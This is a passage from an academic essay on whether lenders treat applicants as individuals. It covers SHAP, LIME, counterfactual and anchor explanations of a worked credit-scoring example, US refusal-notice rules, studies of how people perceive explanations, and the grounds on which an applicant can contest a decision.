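Schauer's point about generalisations doesn't justify refusing to consider A as a possible exception. The lender only has to check whether a more relevant generalisation applies to A, just as people do when they adjust a prediction about someone who has broken a leg.

A more serious worry is that treating people individually requires more personal data. A has to tell a lender about an illness, and other borrowers might have to disclose a psychiatric admission or a violent partner. If most people with a good excuse reveal it, lenders may start to assume the worst about anyone who says nothing. As Binns points out, the records needed to recognise exceptions may still never exist, because lenders do not find out whether people with low credit scores would have repaid loans they never received. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with A's profile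 will never learn whether the former hospital patients among them would have repaid.

Checking also costs money, and other borrowers may pay for it. Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson both allow decision-makers to rely on statistics when individual information is too expensive to get. Cen and Raghavan make a similar allowance by tying the amount of care to the possible harm. Tying care to harm makes the duty affordable, but weakens it where each decision does little harm. A series of small refusals could leave someone without credit, although no single lender did enough harm to owe them much attention.

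Considering people individually can favour those who plead well. The landlords who talked to applicants were more forgiving, but only towards applicants whose explanations persuaded them. A confident applicant with a doctor's letter will probably do better than someone equally reliable who is embarrassed, writes poorly or doesn't know that explanations are allowed. Built-in exceptions avoid this problem but favour people whose troubles are familiar to whoever writes the rules. A lender could reduce both kinds of unfairness by asking every applicant with missed payments the same short question and accepting simple forms of proof. It could then record which explanations, including unfamiliar ones, came from people who repaid.

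## Showing a person's part in a decision by explaining the model's output

A lender that has refused A may have no record of what its staff thought of the letter, but it can run the model on A's data again. If changing one entry in A's record changes the score, that entry evidently contributed to the original score. Many researchers think explanations of this kind can show people how their own data affected the result. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to rely on a loan officer's memory. An explanation can also expose mistakes. If the lender attributes the refusal to three missed payments, A can point out that there were only two.

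Suppose the lender has now replaced its table with an equation:

risk in % = 6 + 4 × (missed payments) + 0.1 × (percentage of credit used).

A's score is still 6 + 8 + 4 = 18, and the lender still refuses anyone who scores above 15. A could check an equation this short by hand. Many real credit models add up the results of hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can tell how a missed payment affects the score by reading the trees. The usual explanation methods therefore run the model on altered versions of a person's data and record how the score or decision changes.

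### Dividing a score among a person's features

Shapley values are a form of *feature attribution*, an explanation that divides a score into amounts credited to each recorded feature. They come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how the members of a team should share their joint earnings when each member's value depends on who else is there. Shapley's solution is to have the members join one at a time, credit each with the increase in earnings when they join, and average each member's credit over every possible order of joining.

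In an explanation, features replace the team members and the score replaces the earnings. The model can't compute a score with a value missing, so the method fills in each feature that has not joined yet with values from other people, who form the *comparison group*.

Take all applicants as the comparison group, and suppose that on average they have missed 0.5 payments and use 30% of their credit. Because the equation is linear, we can put these averages straight into it:

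- With the group's averages for both features, the score is 6 + 2 + 3 = 11.
- With A's missed payments and the group's credit use, it is 6 + 8 + 3 = 17.
- With the group's missed payments and A's credit use, it is 6 + 2 + 4 = 12.
- With both of A's values, it is 18.

Adding missed payments before credit use raises the score from 11% to 17%, and adding them after it raises the score from 12% to 18%. The increase is 6 percentage points in either order, so the Shapley value of missed payments is 6. The Shapley value of credit use is 1. Together, the two values account for the whole difference between A's 18% and the average of 11%.

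For a model with *n* features, let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the features in the set *S* have A's values and the rest come from the comparison group. The Shapley value of feature *j* is the sum, over every set *S* that leaves out *j*, of

[ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. The order makes no difference in A's model, but it does when features interact. If two features raise the score only in combination, whichever joins last is credited with the whole increase. Averaging over the orders splits that credit between them.

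The exact calculation grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have more than a million possible sets, and for each set the computer has to run the model once for every member of the comparison group. Most people therefore use SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, many of which estimate the answer from samples.

Mixing two people's data can also produce a borrower who couldn't exist. Suppose someone owes £2,000 on a card with a £5,000 limit, so the file shows 40% of the credit in use. If the method replaces the balance with another person's £4,000 and leaves the other entries alone, the file still shows 40% when the true figure is 80%. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids this by replacing the balance, limit and percentage together. This makes the explanation less specific,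 because a large contribution from the three combined doesn't show whether the balance is too high or the limit too low.

### The reference class inside the explanation

The lender could have chosen another comparison group. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the gap between the person's value and the group's average, so it is easy to see what would have happened:

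| Comparison group | Average missed payments | Average credit use | Average score | Contribution of A's missed payments | Contribution of A's credit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | 30% | 11% | +6 | +1 |
| Approved applicants | 0.1 | 20% | 8.4% | +7.6 | +2 |
| Everyone who missed two payments | 2 | 50% | 19% | 0 | −1 |
| Approved applicants who missed two payments | 2 | 6% | 14.6% | 0 | +3.4 |

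Every row correctly explains the same score for the same person. Compared with all applicants, A has a high score mainly because of the missed payments. Compared with others who missed two payments, A looks slightly better than average, and the missed payments contribute nothing. If the lender compares A only with people it approved despite two missed payments, A's credit use explains the entire gap. A might respond to the top row by writing about the hospital stay, and to the bottom row by paying off a credit card.

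This is the reference class problem again. The lender used one group of people to calculate A's score and now needs a group to explain it, but the mathematics gives no more guidance on which group to choose than it did before. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that changing the comparison group changes the quantity that the method estimates. We therefore can't treat the four rows as more or less accurate measurements of a single true contribution.

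Some comparison groups suit a question better than others. A wants to know why the lender refused this application when it approved others, which is a reason to compare A with approved applicants. But the comparison could include all approved applicants or only those who resemble A, and the two groups point to different features.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this choice matters. They simulated a population of credit records, so that they knew everyone's true risk, and trained a model made of decision trees, which turned down the riskiest 20%. In each of five rounds, they explained the scores of 400 declined applicants by comparing each one with 50 people who had only just passed. When they drew those 50 at random, the leading reason was past payment problems for 57% of declined applicants and credit cards and similar accounts for 26%. When they instead picked the 50 just-passing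 people whom the model's trees sorted most like the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of applicants.

One simulated applicant had a serious recent payment problem and used 53% of the available credit. The payment problem was the leading reason when the applicant was compared with the random group. The more similar group also had payment problems but used only 27% of their credit on average, so the leading reason became the applicant's credit use. Errors in the model mattered much less than the choice of comparison group. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula and kept the same comparison people, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. The exact figures depend on how they built the population, but the example doesn't seem peculiar to simulated data.

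The explanation also depends on how the lender records a feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives an example from American income data in which one person's explanation changes when the analyst sorts ages into bands. A's explanation could change in a similar way if the lender replaced "number of missed payments" with two yes-or-no entries, "has missed a payment" and "has missed a second payment", each worth 4 points. If nobody has missed more than two, every score stays the same. But if 35% of applicants have missed at least one payment and 15% have missed two, A's 6 points are now divided into 2.6 for the first entry and 3.4 for the second. In a larger model, a lender could split a feature this way to play it down, since another feature that contributes 4 points would rank below the original entry but above both of the new ones.

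### Local slopes, nearest approvals and sufficient rules

Other methods seem to avoid the problem because they have no explicit comparison group. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, approximates a complicated model near one person with a simple one. The software creates many altered copies of the person's record, runs the model on all of them and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Then it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

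Σ *w*(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + (a penalty for complexity),

where the sum runs over the altered copies *z*, *f* is the original model and *w*(*z*) is the weight. The result is usually a short list of slopes.

A's model is already linear, so apart from the effect of the penalty, LIME would return the model's own equation: 4 points for each missed payment and 0.1 for each percentage point of credit used. Suppose the lender also adds 5 points for anyone who uses more than half of their credit. A uses 40%, so A's score doesn't change. If LIME draws its copies evenly from 30% to 50% credit use, the slope is still 0.1. If it draws them evenly from 0% to 80%, some copies receive the extra 5 points, and the slope rises to about 0.19. Someone has to decide how far "near A" extends, and that choice affects the explanation much as the choice of a comparison group does.

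LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students said they trusted it. After LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background, only 3 did. An explanation might well be the easiest way to find out if a lender's model depended on something equally irrelevant.

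A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what change in the person's recorded data would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as something that lenders could give people without opening up the model. Their method searches for the record *x*′ closest to the person's own record *x* that gets the desired result. For A, that means minimising the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) among records that score 15% or less. There are two obvious candidates:

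- With one missed payment fewer, A would have scored 6 + 4 + 4 = 14% and got the loan.
- With credit use of 10%, A would have scored 6 + 8 + 1 = 15% and also got the loan.

To say which of these is closer, we have to compare one missed payment with 30 percentage points of credit use. One way is to divide each change by the standard deviation of that factor among applicants. If the standard deviations are 0.74 missed payments and 25 percentage points, removing a missed payment is a change of 1.35 standard deviations and cutting credit use is a change of 1.2, so the lender would tell A about credit use. If the standard deviation of credit use were 20 points instead, cutting it would be a change of 1.5, and the lender would tell A about the missed payment. Which approval is nearest therefore depends partly on the other applicants.

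The statement about credit use is more helpful to A, who can pay off a card but can't undo a payment missed while in the hospital. But it describes only the model, so it doesn't guarantee approval next year, when the lender may have a new model or threshold, or show that paying off the card would make A more likely to repay the loan.

*Anchors*, which the inventors of LIME proposed in 2018, work in the opposite direction. An anchor is a rule that fits the person and nearly always leads to the same decision, whatever the values of the other features. More precisely, a rule *R* is an anchor for A if

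P( the model refuses *z*, given that *z* satisfies *R* ) ≥ 0.95,

where *z* is a randomly generated applicant and 0.95 is a typical choice of minimum. Among the rules that pass, the method prefers the one that covers the most people.

"At least two missed payments and credit use above 10%" is an anchor for A, because the equation gives everyone who fits it more than 15%. Whether "at least two missed payments" is enough by itself depends on the random applicants. If 96% of those who fit this shorter rule use more than 10% of their credit, the rule passes and credit use drops out of the explanation, but it fails if only 80% do. An anchor describes what the model does and doesn't mean that people who fit it fail to repay. Most borrowers with A's profile did repay.

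Freiesleben and colleagues prove limits on how far LIME, counterfactuals and anchors can support a challenge to a decision. A faces a simpler obstacle.

### A fact that was never an input

Explanations from these methods can't include the hospital stay, because the methods all alter the features in A's record and run the model again, and the record has no entry for hospital stays. Even a perfect explanation of this score would contain only missed payments and credit use, since nothing else went into the score.

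The lender could still add a line for the hospital stay. Its Shapley value would be exactly 0, because including the stay never changes the score, and this would honestly show A that the model had no access to that fact. But a feature that the model does use can also get a zero. When the lender compared A with other people who had missed two payments, the missed payments got a zero, although the equation adds 4 points for each one. Someone who sees only the list of contributions can't tell whether the model doesn't use a feature or the person matches the comparison group on it.

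If the lender recorded A's hospital stay and the new equation took off 2 points for it, A would score 16% and the lender would still refuse. If 3% of applicants have had a hospital stay, its Shapley value against all applicants is −2 × (1 − 0.03) = −1.94. The list A receives would now include the stay, with a number showing that it counted in A's favour. The list would prove only that the stay was an input, and every other applicant with a hospital stay would see the same −1.94.

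### How American lenders choose the reasons for a refusal

In the United States, a creditor that turns down a consumer must state the main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Congress introduced this duty in 1976, and Regulation B sets out the details. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), legislators hoped that creditors would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so they could improve their position or correct an error.

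The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, covers these notices in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the creditor "actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a scoring system may name only factors in that system, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what that factor has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. But the regulation doesn't allow a creditor to say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

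The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either from applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score or from all applicants.

The two approaches can give A different notices. Compared with all applicants, A's missed payments add 6 points of risk and credit use adds 1, so the lender might list both. Suppose that the people who were only just approved had missed one payment on average and used 45% of their credit, giving them an average score of 14.5%. Compared with them, A's missed payments raise the risk by 4 points and credit use lowers it by half a point, so the lender would name only the missed payments. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approach, which gives lenders a fair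 amount of discretion.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo adapted Shapley values to this task in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Their method picks a reference point among the applications that the model would accept, takes the difference between its risk and the declined applicant's, and divides this difference among the features. The method allows several reference points, and the researchers illustrated it with an imaginary applicant who had a favourable value on every feature, set at the 75th percentile. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank later applied for a patent on the method.

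Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the threshold would serve applicants better. A notice should explain why this person did not qualify, and comparison with an excellent applicant may draw attention to shortcomings that many approved people share. This seems right, and it fits the commentary's example of applicants who only just passed. But the argument doesn't settle which of the people near the threshold to use, and that choice changed many of the leading reasons in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

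Shapley values can also put the reasons in an unhelpful order. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems, whose effects are measured in log-odds, a scale on which larger numbers mean higher risk. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Yet reducing credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than removing either of the listed problems. If the figure for credit use was a mistake in the file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

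Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix that example but fail in others. Sometimes a penalty applies if either of two problems is present, so an applicant with both gains nothing by removing one, and the ranking would give neither problem any importance. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to use the purpose of the notice to justify how it divides joint effects among features.

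Under the commentary, if an officer judges an application without a score, the reasons must relate to the factors in the record that the officer actually reviewed. If the lender refuses an application because of its score, the reasons must come from the score alone. Some lenders send applications with borderline scores to an officer, and if the officer refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. So if A was refused because of the 18% alone, an accurate notice can't refer to the hospital stay. Even if an officer read the letter and was sympathetic, the notice might not mention it, because the notice lists only reasons for refusing.

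These requirements were still in force at the end of 2026, although the rules around them had changed. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular clarifying that creditors must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In April 2026 it published a rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which says that the underlying statute doesn't prohibit neutral lending practices merely because they affect some protected groups worse than others. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The rule amended several sections of Regulation B but not the section on refusal notices or its commentary.

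Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027, Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Banks there will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors. That would help someone whose file contains a false entry. A's file is accurate but doesn't explain the two payments, and a right to correct errors may not cover that omission.

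### Different explanations from the same calculation

Even after a lender has chosen a comparison group, it may get a different explanation each time it runs SHAP. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model confidently classes Alice as a bad credit risk. SHAP first lists the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the three main factors. A second run with the same model and data lists her savings, current account and credit history instead.

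Comparing Alice with everyone in the training data would usually take too long, so the software compares her with a sample. Hwang and colleagues used 100 people per sample, a common choice, and repeated each explanation five times. One set of explanations for 9,000 loan applicants took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor, so a lender might run the calculation only once.

The results varied greatly between datasets. With a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 loan records, two runs disagreed about the leading feature in 42.9% of comparisons. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. With the same type of network on two smaller datasets, one about German borrowers and one about diabetes, the usual leading feature came first in about 96% to 97% of runs. Alice's case comes from the German data, so it must be quite unusual there.

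The instability is easy to overlook because the contributions themselves barely change. Hwang and colleagues first measured the overall distance between the numbers in two explanations, and by that measure almost no pair of runs differed much. But a notice ranks the features, and tiny changes can reorder features that contribute nearly equal amounts. The order in A's explanation would be safe because the contributions are far apart. With samples of 100 applicants, the contribution of the missed payments would usually fall between 5.4 and 6.6 points. If the standard deviation of credit use is 25 points, its contribution would usually fall between 0.5 and 1.5.

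An explanation can be unstable even when the model's prediction is confident. On the large loan dataset, explanations for people with very high or very low scores sometimes varied more than explanations for people in the middle. Retraining the model added variation, particularly on the smaller datasets. Hwang and colleagues couldn't attribute all the remaining variation to the choice of comparison people, because the software also picks combinations of features at random, which they couldn't fully control.

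A lender could get the same explanation every time by fixing the random sample or summarising the population in a few typical profiles. Hwang and colleagues tested the use of typical profiles. Repeated runs agreed much better, but on the large loan dataset the top three features often differed from those in an explanation that used the full training data. The lender's explanation would then be consistent, but it would compare the applicant with a slightly different population. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much the ranking changes. Before sending a refusal notice, a lender could at least check whether the reasons it plans to name rank highest in most runs.

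### How people receive explanations

Whether an explanation is accurate and whether people find it fair are separate matters, and researchers have studied the second mostly with invented cases. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, compared four styles of explanation for decisions such as loans and promotions. For A, they might look like this:

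- An *input influence* explanation lists how strongly each factor counted: missed payments a lot, credit use a little.
- A *sensitivity* explanation is a counterfactual: with credit use of 10%, the lender would have approved the loan.
- A *case-based* explanation describes a similar past customer: someone with two missed payments who used 41% of their credit defaulted.
- A *demographic* explanation gives group rates: 18% of borrowers with this profile defaulted.

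Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people and ran two online experiments with 325 and 65 participants. The remark in the title comes from the interviews. Some participants found it undignified for a computer to judge a person from a few numbers, some objected to drawing conclusions about one person from what others had done, and some thought particular factors arbitrary. These complaints are mostly about the decision procedure, and explaining it more clearly wouldn't remove them. It might make them worse, since in the demographic style the lender says openly that it judged A by other people's defaults.

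In the larger experiment, where each person saw only one style, the style made little difference to how fair people thought the decisions were, and the situation mattered more. Style did matter in the smaller experiment, where the same people saw all four, and case-based explanations tended to do worse than sensitivity explanations. Real applicants normally receive one explanation from one lender, so the larger experiment is probably the better guide to how A would react.

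In *Explaining Models*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the same four styles on about 160 online workers, using a model trained on the COMPAS recidivism data. They also found that people considered some styles less fair than others. Explanations of individual cases were better at exposing unequal treatment of similar defendants, and people's existing opinions about algorithms affected their judgements. Neither study found one style that was best for every purpose.

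Patients have a related worry, that a machine will overlook what is special about their own case. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, calls this *uniqueness neglect*. The researchers offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. Of those offered a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with a little over a quarter of those offered a computer, although the students had read that both were equally accurate. In further experiments, the researchers traced much of this reluctance to uniqueness neglect. People who considered themselves more unusual than others were more reluctant. The reluctance went away when the computer only supported a doctor's decision, or when people were choosing for someone else.

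Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found a similar reaction in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*. In four laboratory experiments and a large trial inside an organisation, people thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them, because they assumed it left out context and qualities that are hard to quantify. A has the same complaint, and the model in A's case does leave these things out.

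People may overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked people how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer. Participants felt they understood the doctor better. When they had to describe the process, their confidence dropped more for the doctor than for the algorithm, which suggests they had understood neither very well. A short explanation of how the algorithm works made people more willing to use it.

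All these studies predate the everyday use of chatbots, so reactions to automated decisions may have changed. Most participants also had little at stake. Someone who has just lost the chance to buy a home might care less about the style of the explanation and more about whether they can use it to get the decision changed.

### Satisfying explanations and true ones

An explanation can satisfy people without containing any information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested this with an app that recommended meals. Some users received real reasons for the recommendations and others received sentences that only looked like reasons, but both groups reported similar trust. With only 30 participants, the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference, but it shows why a lender shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its explanations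 are accurate.

Patients' resistance to the computer also disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described its care as personalised to each patient. A lender could describe its loans the same way without changing the model. If A believed the lender, A would feel that someone had considered the hospital stay, even though the score still came from missed payments and credit use.

A developer can also deceive people who rely on these explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed how to build a model that discriminates but whose explanations look innocent. LIME and many versions of SHAP test a model on artificial records, which a computer can often tell from real ones. The paper's model predicted reoffending from race when given a real person's record, and from an irrelevant feature when given an artificial one. The explanation methods then frequently reported the irrelevant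 feature as the main factor. An outside examiner would have to test such a model on real records to discover what it does.

Even when no one is trying to deceive, it is not obvious what counts as a true explanation. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model behaves for a particular person. Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the features listed in the explanation and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another removes those features and checks whether the result changes. For example, a lender might automatically refuse anyone with either a bankruptcy or a recent court judgment, and an applicant might have both. An explanation that includes only the bankruptcy does well on the first test, because the bankruptcy alone is enough for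 refusal, but fails the second, because the court judgment still leads to refusal once the bankruptcy is removed.

Even a faithful explanation doesn't show how much a fact reveals about default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this by how much the odds of default change when we learn the fact after we already know everything else in the record. In their example, people who match an applicant in all other respects have a default rate of 10%, and adding the applicant's card balances and limits raises it to 20%. The odds rise from 10:90 to 20:80, a factor of 2.25. Suppose instead that a file records the same late payment in two places. Once we know one entry, the other adds no information, so each entry scores zero by this measure. A model may still add points for both, and a faithful explanation would then list both as reasons, so the applicant might conclude that there were two separate grounds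 for concern.

The most useful thing the lender could add to the usual explanation for A is probably a sentence about what the model did not use. The lender could say that missed payments and credit use produced the 18%, that it compared A with people who only just got approval, and that the model has no information about why A missed payments. A would probably not find this satisfying, but would know that the hospital stay had no effect on the score and that only a person who could depart from the score could take the stay into account.

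## Evidence that can overturn a decision about one person

A can seek *recourse* by accepting the decision, paying off some of the credit card and applying again. Or A can choose *contestation* and argue that the refusal was a mistake that the lender should reverse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a job applicant called Kenji. The employer's model would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white and everything else stayed the same. Kenji could gain the experience and apply again, but the effect of his race gives him grounds to demand that the employer withdraw this rejection.

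Recourse requires A to do the work and may not succeed. Cutting credit use to 10% would be enough under the lender's present equation, but paying off a card takes months, and the lender may update its model in that time. If the first number in the equation rises from 6 to 7, A will score 16% and the lender will refuse again. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, find that advice designed to survive such updates tends to steer people towards majority behaviour, which disadvantages underrepresented groups. They suggest that lenders share the burden by choosing, among equally good new models, one under which their earlier advice still works. Even without an update, advice that works for one model can fail for another that is about equally accurate. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, notes that there may be no change the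 person can manage that satisfies all of these models.

A can contest the lender's decision without changing anything, but needs evidence that the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations of a model's output can't provide that evidence.

### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. This lender has chosen a threshold *τ* of 15%, and it refuses A if

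*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*,

where *x̃* is A's record and *p̂* is the model. Ideally it would use *p*(*x*), the true default rate among people who share A's true features. The lender's number can differ from the ideal one because the record is wrong or because the model is. This gives four levels of error, from the weakest ground for a challenge to the strongest:

- *Somewhere inaccuracy*: the model gives a wrong score to some possible applicant whose features are close to A's.
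- *Somewhere contestability*: the lender would make the wrong decision about some such applicant.
- *Epistemic contestability*: the decision about A is wrong, given A's true features and the lender's threshold.
- *Normative contestability*: the decision about A doesn't match the actual outcome, because A would have repaid.

Most models make some errors, so finding one in cases similar to A's is a weak reason to approve A. Normative errors are also common, since most people with A's profile would repay, but none of them can prove this in advance. Refusing them may still be epistemically correct if the default rate for people with their features really is 18%. In practice, A has to look for evidence of an epistemic error.

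### Why explanations reach only the lower levels

Many scholars hope that explanations will expose mistakes by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a clash in 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree that classified 68% of applicants correctly. Approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks. Yet even this absurd result doesn't prove that the applicant should have got the loan, because the model's mistake may have been approving 1,382 rather than refusing 1,344.

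The same thing can happen when the applicant's intuition is certainly correct. In a counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues (with one figure changed slightly), a lender knows one number about each applicant, *x*, which is between 0 and 1. An applicant's true chance of repaying is *x*. The lender wants to approve people whose chance is above 50%, but its model estimates the chance as 2*x* for applicants with *x* below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* for everyone else. The lender therefore approves applicants with *x* between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses the rest.

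An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. The counterfactual explanation is that someone at 0.26 would have got 52% and been approved. The applicant rightly objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. But their real chances of repaying are 20% and 26%, so the lender should refuse both, and the error that the explanation exposed is the approval at 0.26.

LIME can mislead an applicant in a similar way. Around *x* = 0.6, it would correctly report that the model's estimate falls as *x* rises, although the true chance of repayment goes up. The model's scores are wrong there, but it still correctly approves everyone near 0.6, so the mismatch doesn't reveal any wrong decisions.

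An anchor may conflict with a rule about what is enough for approval, such as "anyone with large savings should get a loan". If enough of the people who fit the anchor also fit the rule, the model must be wrong about some of them. In the counterexample for anchors, the person who receives the explanation doesn't fit the rule, so the model's errors are about other people. The argument therefore has a gap, since it leaves out applicants who do fit a correct rule of this kind. Such an applicant would have good grounds for reversal, but they would come from the rule, so the applicant wouldn't need the anchor.

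Explanations can still be useful at an earlier stage. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. In their example, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. The likely reasoning is that vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him that he should challenge the assumption about iron, and he can use his diagnosis as evidence. An explanation could help A in the same way, by showing that the missed payments matter most and that the letter should concentrate on them.

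Sometimes a counterfactual alone is enough to overturn a decision, because it shows that the decision depended on something the decision-maker is not allowed to use, as in Kenji's case. That is a complaint about discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside to focus on whether decisions fit the evidence.

### Disagreement among equally good models

A might find that other models, just as good as the lender's, would have approved the loan. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure and varies only choices that it has no good reason to settle one way or the other. Of these, 30 would approve A and 70 would refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if A's data are correct,

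P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about A) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3.

If A's features warrant approval, 70 models are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30% of the models are wrong about A.

The 30% is the minimum share of models that are wrong about A, not the chance that A's refusal is wrong. If A's features warrant refusal, the 30 wrong models are the ones that would have approved A, and the lender used one of the others. The chance that this refusal is wrong depends on how probable it is that approval was the right decision, and we can't calculate that from the vote.

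The disagreement weakens the lender's justification, because the lender can't defend the refusal just by pointing to the model it happened to use if the others are equally good. Black, Raghavan and Barocas call this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase that Haghighat and colleagues quote. Creel and Hellman, however, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, cites their view and proposes sending unstable cases to a human reviewer. Human review seems the right response to a 30–70 split, which is a good reason to reconsider the decision but a poor reason to reverse it automatically.

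The reviewer should also look at how far apart the scores are. If the 30 models give A 14.5% and the 70 give 16%, the lender expects either to gain £10 or to lose £20 on the loan, so it could easily give A the benefit of the doubt. If the 30 give 5% and the 70 give 40%, the lender expects either to gain £200 or to lose £500, and it should find out which models are wrong about people like A.

The result also depends on who chooses the models. Freiesleben and colleagues want them drawn at random and without regard to the applicant's features, because a lender could otherwise pick models that all refuse the applicant. A small set of models tends to understate disagreement. Suppose half of all suitable models would approve A, but the lender trains only two. Half the time, the two will agree and the lender will report no disagreement. Its estimate of the lower bound will average 25%, when the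 true figure is 50%.

All this assumes that the model makes the decision. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers have rarely tested whether disagreement among models carries through to the decisions of the people who use them.

### Wrong data and what-if access

An error in the data can give A a much clearer case. Suppose one of the two missed payments was a duplicate entry. With only one missed payment, A scores 14% and qualifies. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender can hardly reject this argument without questioning the model it relies on.

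One proposal for helping people make such arguments is *what-if access*, which lets a person submit a limited number of altered records and see the model's output for each. A could enter one missed payment, see an output of 14%, and know that the duplicate is worth correcting. If changing an old address on file made no difference to the output, A could leave that correction for later.

People need to see their record before they can look for errors in it. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record overstates her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio and gave a figure above her real one. The bank could find the error more simply and reliably by showing Aisha the record and asking whether it is right.

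What-if access is more valuable when people suspect something their record can't show, such as discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if we change only her sex or only her race, but accept her if we change both. With *k* yes-or-no features, there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations to test, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones, so Huang and Grote want people to choose their own queries.

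Huang and Grote also accept that companies will have to limit the number of queries. With enough of them, people could reconstruct the model, work out private information about others or learn to manipulate their applications. If the lender disclosed the scores, three well-chosen queries would reveal A's entire equation. Under a limit, applicants need to ask the right questions, and many won't know what those are. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers who understand the model and have seen earlier disputes, although this would add to the cost.

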